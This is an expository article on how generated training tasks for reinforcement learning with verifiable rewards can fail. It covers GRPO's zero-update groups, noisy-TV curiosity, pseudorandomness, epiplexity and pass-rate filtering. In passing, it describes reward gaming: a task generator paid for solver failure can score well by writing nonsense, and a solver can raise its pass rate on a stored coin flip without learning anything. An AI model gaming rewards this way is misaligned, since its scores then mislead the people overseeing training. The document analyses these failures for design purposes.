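# Telling learnable difficulty apart from irreducible randomness in automatically generated training tasks

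## Kinds of task a model can fail, and why they look alike

In automatic task generation, a program, usually a language model, writes the problems on which another model trains. Most of these problems are used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training makes the attempts that passed the check more likely. People wrote the first collections of such problems, but as models improve, they start to solve these problems every time and stop learning from them. Experts who can write harder ones are slow and expensive, so developers also use models to write them.

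A good training task is one the model gets wrong now but would get right after practice. It is easy to measure whether the model fails now, but hard to tell whether practice would help. Models also fail at predicting coin flips, at questions that omit necessary information, and at valid questions with wrong answer keys. A list of failures does not distinguish these tasks from each other or from ones the model could learn.

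### The loop of generator, solver and verifier

A task generator writes a task, usually with a stored reference answer used to judge whether attempts are correct. A solver, the model in training, makes several separate attempts. A verifier, such as a string comparison, a test suite or another model, marks each one. A training update then shifts the solver toward its better attempts. In many systems the generator also trains, on a reward that depends on the solver's marks. The cycle then repeats.

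*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to both write and solve tasks. In one of its three task types, the model writes a short Python program and an input, the Python interpreter runs the program, and the output becomes the reference answer. The model must then work out that output from the program's text. R-Zero, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Questioning the Questions*, does not use an interpreter. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer serves as the reference.

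Generators need to be steered toward the right difficulty. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a small model write coding puzzles without this steering. They wanted puzzles that a given solver gets right one to three times in eight attempts. Only 10.1% of the puzzles qualified for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and 5.3% for one with 7 billion.

The most direct way to push a generator toward harder tasks is to reward it when the solver fails. OpenAI researchers did this for robotic manipulation in 2021 under the name asymmetric self-play, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applied it to text. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* that the solver's accuracy on an invalid problem is zero, so a generator trained on this reward can score very well by writing nonsense.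 Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving no reward for tasks the solver never solves or always solves. For other tasks, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 7/8, and a task never solved gets 0. This rule removes the reward for nonsense, but also for every valid problem that is slightly too hard for the solver.

### Why eight failures produce no update

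There is a reason on the solver's side, too, for not paying for zeros. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, judges each attempt only against the other attempts at the same task. The solver makes a group of G attempts, the verifier gives them marks r₁ to r_G, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the G marks) / (standard deviation of the G marks)

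The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. If one of eight attempts passes, with a pass scored 1 and a fail scored 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so a single lucky success can strongly affect the update.

If all eight attempts fail, every mark is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. The denominator is 0 too, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to it. The advantage is then exactly 0 for all eight attempts. Since the advantage multiplies each attempt's gradient, the task contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

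Rescaling does not help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the division, but the numerators are still zero. *DAPO* (2025) scores a failure as −1 instead of 0, but the mean of a failed group is then also −1, so the differences are still zero. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed. The DAPO system discards groups that all fail or all succeed, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. Adding that step raised its solver's score from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

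The attempts in a failed group can fail in quite different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one group of eight in detail. Four attempts reached the 8,192-token limit without calling the available code interpreter. A fifth ran out of tokens after a single failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a program whose logic was wrong. Under GRPO, all eight score zero, which hides differences that a human tutor would take into account when giving advice.

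People who build these systems disagree about what to do with a task that the solver never gets right. Wolf and colleagues count it as too hard. Cai and colleagues think a model most needs these problems because they lie at the limit of its ability. They sample each problem up to 256 times and have a teacher model write worked solutions for a few near that limit. Lai and colleagues give the generator the full reward for such a problem, provided that a separate check has found it sound. Any of these approaches can be sensible, depending on why the solver failed.

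### Names for the reasons

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the standard division of uncertainty into two kinds. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from what a model has not yet learned, and informative data shrinks it. For example, a solver that has never seen a certain theorem has reducible uncertainty about the problems that need it. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and would remain even with infinite data, as when a solver must predict a fair coin flip.

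Generated tasks can also be infeasible or invalid. An infeasible task has a correct answer, which a verifier might be able to confirm instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find it. An invalid task has no determinate answer. Li and colleagues found ambiguous definitions, missing conditions and contradictory assumptions in R-Zero's questions. They drew 200 questions from each round of the loop and had a stronger model judge them. It rated 76.5% as valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth.

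Some tasks are sound but have a wrong reference answer. In the notation of *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), the label used in training, ỹ(x), differs from the true solution, y\*(x), to the prompt x. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and wrong labels for about 20% of PRM800K, a collection of graded reasoning steps. A verifier can also reject a correct answer when the reference is correct. One audit in the synthesis found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct and had most often been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

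A task is learnable if a given solver would improve on it under a given training method and budget. These conditions matter because the same problem can be learnable in one training run and unlearnable in another.

### Six tasks

Six invented tasks make the differences concrete.

| Task | What the solver faces | Kind | Successes in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A valid contest problem that the solver gets right 2% of the time | Hard, may be learnable | Usually 0 |
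| B | The same problem, stored with a wrong reference answer | Wrong reference answer | 0, unless the solver makes the matching mistake |
| C | Give the output of a program that prints a fair coin flip | Irreducible randomness | About 4 |
| D | Find an input whose SHA-256 hash equals a given random value | Infeasible | 0 |
| E | A word problem that lacks a needed condition, with the generator's guess as reference answer | Invalid | 0, unless the solver guesses alike |
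| F | A valid problem on which success comes only after a long plateau in training | Learnable, but late | 0 until the plateau ends |

All eight attempts at task A fail with probability 0.98^8, or about 85%. Eight failures are weak evidence in any case, because a task with a 31% pass rate still produces them about one time in twenty. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined a set of hard prompts that earlier work had found resistant to learning. Performance on these prompts did improve, at roughly a third of the rate for learnable ones, and which prompts belonged to the set was much less reproducible than they had expected.

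The solver is as capable in task B as in task A, but the verifier rejects its rare correct attempts, which would have earned +2.65. Real tasks come close to this. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks graded by test suites. The tests rejected valid solutions in 74% of the tasks the solver never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Often the tests required something the task description left out. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the solver's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

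Suppose the verifier for task C runs the program afresh for each attempt. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of passing, whatever the solver answers. In about 71% of groups of eight, between three and five attempts pass, and all eight fail in only one group in 256 on average. An even split gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, which produces a full-sized update in a random direction. C also gets the highest possible value of p(1−p), a popular score for choosing training tasks. If the generator had instead run the program once and stored the result, the solver could learn to repeat that result. Its pass rate would climb to 100% without the solver getting any better at predicting a new flip.

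SHA-256, in task D, is a function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Checking a proposed input takes a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method makes it practical to find a correct one, and blind guessing would need about 10⁷⁷ tries. A generator can write any number of tasks like this with very little compute, and a filter that only tests whether a task is well formed and gradable will accept them.

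Task E might read, "Mara buys six boxes of pencils and gives ten pencils away. How many does she have left?" The problem doesn't give the number of pencils per box. The generator used twelve and stored 62 as the answer. A solver that uses ten answers 50 and fails, as does a solver that correctly replies that the question cannot be answered. But if the generator and solver are copies of one model, both may use twelve, and then E looks easy. Problems with missing information are simple to make on purpose. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) takes solvable word problems, deletes one sentence that contains a number from each, and checks automatically that the rest is unsolvable.

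Task F can be learned, but it looks hopeless for a long time. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) contains a theorem about an idealized solver that trains on tasks of increasing length. At each new length, the reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly until the solver masters that length. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in practice, on programming tasks that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. Training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and during this phase fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. After training switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate jumped suddenly and eventually reached nearly 100%.

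A model may never begin to solve F without help of that kind. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model on a graph-search puzzle that it initially never solved. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity or finer credit assignment all failed. Adding easier puzzles to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm. So whether F is learnable depends partly on which other tasks are in the pool.

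A model can thus score 0 out of 8 on each of A, B, D, E and F. It scores about 4 on C, which makes C look like the best training task of the six.

### The noisy television

Researchers had met the coin-flip problem earlier, in work on curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 games and simulated environments with no score or goal to guide them. A network predicts what the agent will see next from what it sees now and the action it takes. The agent's reward is the prediction error, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what came next. Errors are large in places the agent has seldom visited, so the reward encourages exploration. This worked surprisingly well, and in Super Mario Bros. the agent discovered 11 levels.

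In an ordinary room, the curiosity reward shrinks as the predictor improves. Where the next image is random, even a perfect predictor keeps making errors, so the expected reward never falls below the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is. The games in the study did not show this effect, so a three-dimensional maze was built to test for it, with nine rooms and the goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only at the goal never found it in any trial. With the curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel, slowed learning drastically, although in very long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

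The television poses the same problem as task C, except that the agent can choose to trigger new random outcomes. One known defence is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. But Burda and colleagues add that the same problem can arise without any randomness, when the learning algorithm is poor, the class of model is too weak, or the agent sees only part of its environment. SHA-256, for example, is deterministic, but its output looks random to any learner of practical size. Similarly, the number of pencils in Mara's boxes may be fixed, but the solver has no way to see it.

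## What counts as random for a learner with limited computation

A solver with limited computation can only guess the input behind a SHA-256 hash, but an observer with unlimited time could try inputs until one matched. So whether something counts as random depends partly on how much the observer can compute. Cryptographers made this idea precise in the 1980s, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turned it into a quantity that can be estimated from a neural network's training.

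### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

The Shannon entropy of a random source X is the average number of bits needed to record what it produces:

H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy measures uncertainty about what a source will produce, so a textbook whose text is already fixed has zero entropy, however much a student could learn from it. A sequence of fair coin flips has the highest entropy possible for its length but contains nothing to learn.

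The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a very short program, but fewer than one in a thousand strings have a program at least 10 bits shorter than themselves. Noise therefore scores highest on this measure too. A novel that compresses to half its length has about the same complexity as a file of the same size that is half coin flips and half zeros. No program can compute K(x) for every x.

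Both measures ignore how much computation is needed, which leads to odd conclusions about generated data. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Its training code is short and could in principle regenerate the trained network, so the network counts as simple despite its size. Finzi and colleagues point out that by the same reasoning synthetic data adds no information beyond the program and the data used to make it, which, taken literally, would make a task generator pointless.

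### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. To be secure, it must pass every efficient test for randomness. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the seed length k. If D is such a test, with output 0 or 1, and G is the generator, then the difference

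|Pr[D(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[D(coin flips) = 1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction: no efficient program that has seen part of the output can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator's code together are a short description of the output. An observer with unlimited time could run all 2^128 seeds, find the one that matches the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest perfectly. But 2^128 is about 3 × 10^38, which is too many seeds to try, so for any real observer the output is in practice as unpredictable as a million coin flips. JAX, a machine learning library, generates its random numbers in a similar way, by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the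 seed as the key.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem. The evidence that they exist is that decades of attacks on the best candidates have failed.

A few lines of code could use such a generator to produce endless training tasks in which the solver sees the first thousand bits and must predict the next one. Every task would have exactly one correct answer and the verifier would never make a mistake, but the solver's pass rate would stay at 50%. If the task also included the seed and the generator's code, finding the next bit would be a long but ordinary calculation, which a solver might learn to carry out.

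### Learning parity with noise

A learner can also be unable to find hidden structure when it has plenty of informative data. In the parity problem, the learner has to find a secret string of m bits. Each example is a random m-bit string with a label, which is 0 if the number of positions where both the secret and the random string have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 1101, both have a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the label is 0.

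Each example is a linear equation, so Gaussian elimination recovers the secret from slightly more than m examples. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives its running time on n equations as on the order of n × m² steps, which a computer can do easily.

In the noisy version, which *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines in full, each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. With a 128-bit secret, 500 examples and an error rate of 10%, the true secret will agree with about 450 of the labels. A wrong candidate will agree with about 250, because it matches each label half the time. The chance that even one of the 2^128 − 1 wrong candidates agrees with 400 or more is below one in 2,000, so the data are almost certainly enough to identify the secret. But a machine that checked a billion billion candidates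 a second would need about ten trillion years to check them all.

Elimination no longer works because it adds equations together, and the errors build up. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of twenty is wrong 49.4% of the time. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) limits this buildup by keeping the sums short, but it needs an enormous number of examples, and its running time grows almost exponentially, roughly as 2^(m/log m).

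The claim that no efficient algorithm exists is a conjecture, and no one appears to have refuted it so far in 2026. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) assumes it to prove that another learning problem is hard. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) still uses the 2003 algorithm. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) looks for a quantum speed-up, but only on a restricted version in which the errors follow certain patterns.

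Other hardness assumptions did weaken during the year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a significantly better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but a task that seems infeasible one year may be feasible the next.

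### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues split the information in a dataset into a part that a learner can absorb and a part that stays unpredictable, for a given amount of computation. They build on the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending a dataset to someone in two parts: first a program that models the data, then the data themselves, encoded with the model's help. A more elaborate model takes more bits to send but shortens the encoding. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, let P\* be the one with the smallest expected total:

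P\* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P\*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the size of the best model that can run within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable with that model. The table compares the measures for three sources that each produce a million bits. The last row assumes that the generator is secure.

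| Source | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity of a typical output | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | Very small |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | Very small | Very small | Very small |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed | At most 128 | At most 128 plus the generator's length | About 1,000,000 | Very small |

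Only the measures with a time limit rate the generator's output as random as coin flips, which is how it would look to a real solver. Finzi and colleagues prove that these measures do so for every secure generator and every polynomial time limit. They prove much less about data rich in structure. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but this lower bound is very small compared with what models seem to learn from text. The evidence that epiplexity is a useful measure therefore comes mostly from experiments.

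### Estimating it from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overstate what it had learned. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training that produced the weights. The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, needs only the loss curve of a run on M items Z₀ to Z_{M−1}:

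|P| ≈ sum over i of [log₂ 1/P_i(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

P_i is the network just before it trains on item i, and P_M is the final network. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per item to 3 over a thousand items, the area is 1,000 bits. If the loss drops from 5 to 3 within the first ten items and stays there, the area is only about 10 bits, because the pattern was simple. If the loss stays at 5 throughout, the area is zero, which can happen either because the data are random or because they contain a pattern that this network has not found.

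Prequential coding is not rigorous, as the paper acknowledges, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be a bound. The more careful method, requential coding, trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates. It sums the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks over the training steps, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. This yields an actual code for the student with a known running time, but the method is typically two to ten times slower than prequential coding. The prequential estimates are usually several times larger, although the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

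Either method needs many training runs. The time limit covers both training a network and running it on the data, so Finzi and colleagues vary the network's size and the length of training, and look for the shortest total description within each time limit.

### What the measurements found

The clearest results come from cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which one of 256 fixed rules sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

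Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted the row about as well as possible, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss did not improve, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity close to zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The programs that produced these three datasets differ only in an eight-entry lookup table, so the length of a generator's code is a poor guide to whether a solver can learn from its tasks.

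Networks can learn to predict Rule 30 over fewer steps. In another experiment, they had to predict 32 cells after only four steps, with some of the starting cells hidden. They eventually reached the best possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Difficulty rose quickly, without a sharp border between learnable and infeasible tasks.

More computation can also reduce the structure a model needs. A network can predict rule 54 by applying the rule repeatedly, which takes a short program but a lot of computation, or by learning shortcuts, such as what happens when two moving patterns collide. As the compute budget grew, measured epiplexity rose while the networks relied on shortcuts, then dropped abruptly once they had enough computation to run the rule step by step.

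The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and putting the position first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Among natural data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

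Finzi and colleagues say repeatedly that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful. The measure counts structure of any kind, including patterns of mistakes, so a generator's tasks could score well even if its stored answers were wrong in a consistent way. The estimates also depend on the type of network, the training method and a limited choice of settings. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be too small to reverse large differences between datasets.

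### Scoring one task or a whole dataset

Epiplexity cannot usefully score a single generated task. The paper's definition for machine learning applies to an entire dataset, usually many independent draws from one source, and estimating epiplexity requires a loss curve over many items.

Finzi and colleagues also show why a version for single strings fails if it splits the shortest fast program for a string into a "model" and "data". The model could always be a tiny interpreter that runs whatever program it receives and stops at the time limit, with everything specific to the string moved into the data. The model would then be the same small size for a textbook as for a page of coin flips.

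A developer could still use epiplexity to compare two generators, or two templates within one generator, after training on thousands of tasks from each. The comparison would have to account for what the solver sees. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the measured structure can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code, because it then has much less to discover. In Absolute Zero, for example, the solver reads the program whose output it has to predict. Finzi and colleagues also measured networks that learn to predict data, so it is unclear how well their estimates would apply to solvers that learn from pass-or-fail marks.

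### The elliptic-curve seeds

A case from cryptography shows how long a simple source can go unrecognized. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Some of each curve's parameters came from hashing a 160-bit number called a seed. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

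Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, recalled making the NIST elliptic curve seeds by hashing a joke sentence, along the lines of a request for a pay raise, but could not remember the wording. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* describes recovering the original text as a historical password-cracking challenge and offers a reward for it.

There was no such text. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that Claude had found the real source. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary Unix random number generator, which had been started from the computer's clock. The original program drew 20 bytes at a time, tried them as a seed and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure from scratch. For the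 curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. About half of the suitable seeds never appeared in the standard, for reasons that are still unknown.

Each seed looks like 160 random bits, but 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any of those seconds and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom. That is far too little to target a small class of weak curves, and an ordinary computer could search all the possibilities. Earlier searchers failed because they were hashing sentences. Their failures were evidence only against the particular sentences they tried, so the seeds could still have had a simple source.

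### Coin flips, hashes and late learners

A developer who knows where the fresh coin flip in task C comes from can classify the task from theory. If the flip comes from physical noise, no amount of training or computation will help predict it. A flip from a program is usually pseudorandom. No practical solver can predict it if the seed is long and secret, but it may be predictable if the seed comes from the clock. When the verifier marks the same answer to task C several times, the marks differ, which does not happen with D and F.

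Theory gives only a conditional answer for task D, inverting SHA-256. If the function is as hard to invert as cryptographers believe, no solver of practical size will learn to do it. The formal definitions describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not strictly cover a single function with a 256-bit output. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 mainly because more than two decades of attacks have failed.

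The theory provides no way to identify task F, which the solver learns only after a long plateau, before that plateau ends. Until then, the solver has failed every attempt at both D and F, so their records are the same. Any test based only on those records must classify both tasks the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, however many more failures are recorded.

Reading the tasks themselves helps, but no efficient test can detect every hidden rule. Such a test would distinguish the output of a secure pseudorandom generator from coin flips, which is impossible by definition. A more specific test can work if someone already knows what to look for. Suppose a solver that has never learned Gaussian elimination gets two parity puzzles, each with 500 equations and a 128-bit secret. All the equations in the first puzzle are correct, but 10% of those in the second are wrong. The solver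 fails both every time. Once it learns elimination, it can solve the first puzzle in a fraction of a second but still has no practical way to solve the second.

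## Selecting tasks by how often the solver succeeds

The simplest clue to whether a solver can learn from a task is how often the solver passes it. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail produces no update, so many systems prefer tasks with intermediate pass rates and often rank them by the learnability score p(1−p), where p is the pass rate.

### The variance of a pass-or-fail mark

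The score is the variance of the mark. Suppose an attempt earns r = 1 with probability p and r = 0 otherwise. The mean of r is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of r² is also p, so

Var(r) = mean of r² − (mean of r)² = p − p² = p(1−p)

The score is 0 at pass rates of 0% and 100% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. Tasks with pass rates of 10% and 90% both score 0.09.

In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster and Foerster (2025) explain the score p(1−p), where p is the solver's success rate, with an intuition from earlier work on training curricula. An attempt gives the solver a success to learn from with probability p, and 1−p is the room left for improvement, so the product roughly measures the expected gain. They took the method from Sampling for Learnability, which applied it to simulated navigation tasks.

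One of their examples is a grade-school word problem that a model solved in four of eight attempts, which gives it the top score. Mrs. Smith wants to buy items "worth $500" and has $500 with her, but finds she needs two-fifths more. The shop offers a 15% discount, and the stored answer is that she still needs $95. The wording is confusing because it values the items at $500, while the worked solution prices them at $700. Some of the four failures may have come from the wording rather than weak arithmetic, but the score is the same either way.

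### From variance to expected improvement

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, link the score to improvement in two steps. Let J be the solver's expected reward. A training step with a small learning rate η moves the solver's weights by η∇J, and to a first approximation

J after the step − J before it ≈ η‖∇J‖²

So the improvement depends on the size of the gradient. The second step limits that size:

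‖∇J‖² ≤ E[‖∇ log π(answer)‖²] × p(1−p)

Here π(answer) is the probability that the solver gives an answer, so the first factor measures how sensitive those probabilities are to the weights. This version applies to algorithms that subtract the average mark from each mark without rescaling. It assumes the sensitivity is uncorrelated with how far the mark is from its average. For p(1−p) to give a useful ranking, the sensitivity must also be similar across tasks. When Foster and colleagues compared the score with the squared gradient directly, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 0.31 to 0.71 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

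The inequality only sets an upper limit on improvement from the next step, so a low score means that the step can bring little improvement, but a high score doesn't guarantee any. In their conference abstract, Foster and colleagues say the theory proves that their method maximises expected improvement, which is more than the inequality supports.

The argument is weaker still for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so cancels the dependence on p. In a group of eight, the squared advantages add up to 8 whether one attempt passes or four do. Only the chance that the group has mixed results still depends on p. It is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 10% and 8% at 1%. Between pass rates of 25% and 75% it is about 90% or higher, so there is little reason to prefer one task in that range over another when training with GRPO.

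Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at p(1−p) from a different direction. In their analysis, the solver maximises its reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best solver under this rule has an exact formula. They measure how far it is from the starting solver by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on the view that a larger distance means more to learn, and state that

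divergence ≥ p(1−p) / (2β²)

Their proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the higher-order terms. The exact divergence is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

With β = 0.1, this value is about 4.3 at a pass rate of 50%, far below the stated minimum of 12.5. It peaks at about 6.7, near a pass rate of 10%. So when the penalty is light, this argument supports choosing tasks that the solver usually fails.

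### Gains in training

At each training step, Foster and colleagues draw four times as many questions as they need, have the solver attempt each one eight times, and train on the quarter with the highest scores. They tried this with three algorithms and three datasets, on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points, for example from 19.1% to 21.8% on MATH. The solver matched the baseline's best result in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. Training time fell by less, because the extra attempts lengthened each step, from 220 to 280 seconds in one set-up.

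Foster and colleagues also started from Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They found plenty of questions with high scores, but training on them barely helped. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones.

Bae and colleagues use thresholds instead of a ranking. Their solver attempts each question 16 times, and the question enters the batch only if its pass rate falls within a chosen band. Sampling continues until the batch is full. For a solver with 3 billion parameters, the average over five mathematics tests was 26.3 without a filter and 30.1 with a band from 30% to 70%. For a solver with 7 billion parameters, the averages were 39.6 and 41.8. A narrower band, from 40% to 60%, needed the fewest updates to overtake the unfiltered run, but filling each batch took so many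 attempts that training could take longer overall.

Filters that removed only easy or only hard questions did worse than no filter, with averages between 23.8 and 25.9. Removing only the questions that the solver never solved lowered the average to 24.9, which the theory does not predict. Some of these differences may be due to chance. One of the five tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by about 0.7 points.

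### Why a coin flip gets the top score

Task C, the fresh coin flip, has a pass rate of 50% whatever the solver answers, so it gets the maximum score of 0.25. But changing the solver cannot raise the expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. This is consistent with the inequality from LILO, which only requires the gradient to be below some positive number. Bae and colleagues' derivation does not cover the task, because it assumes that a given answer always earns the same mark.

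Foster and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a similar example: "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?" They add that the score does not reflect whether a question is worth learning.

The problem grows during training, because learnable tasks score lower as the solver masters them, while coin flips keep the maximum score. If 2% of the questions are coin flips, a filter that keeps the highest-scoring quarter can raise their share of the batch to 8%. Foster and colleagues had trouble finding enough high-scoring questions as the solver improved on GSM8K, and in one set-up they kept only the highest-scoring eighth. With that filter, the same coin flips could make up 16% of the batch.

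### Sampling error near zero

A pass rate estimated from a few attempts is least reliable where successes are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.99^8, or 92%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires n attempts, where

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 299

At a pass rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts. With only eight attempts, either task will usually score 0, the same as an infeasible task such as inverting SHA-256.

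More attempts would reveal the difference but hardly change the ranking, because the true score at a pass rate of 1% is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum. Ranking such a task low is reasonable if the aim is a large next update, since a random group of attempts will rarely contain a success. But the score is a poor guide to what the solver could learn with hints, worked solutions or practice on easier tasks.

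Eight attempts are usually enough for tasks in the middle of the range. A task with a pass rate of 50% has a 93% chance of producing two to six successes, which gives it an estimated score of at least 0.19. With fewer attempts, even these tasks can drop out. Foster and colleagues describe a method that starts with two attempts per question and adds more in proportion to the estimated score. It produced batches with nearly as high scores using a quarter of the sampling. But a question with a pass rate of 50% has an even chance of giving the same result twice, in which case its estimated score is 0 and it gets no more attempts.

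### Rewarding the generator for difficulty

When pass rates decide the generator's reward, they influence which tasks it writes in the first place. Zhao and colleagues chose Absolute Zero's reward, 1 minus the success rate for tasks with mixed results, because they expected tasks with occasional successes to offer the richest feedback. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested an alternative that is largest when the solver succeeds half the time:

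reward = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|, or 0 if all attempts agree

The table compares these rewards with the learnability score and with the target that Wolf and colleagues use.

| Successes in 8 attempts | p(1−p) | Absolute Zero | Chae and colleagues | Target of Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
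| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
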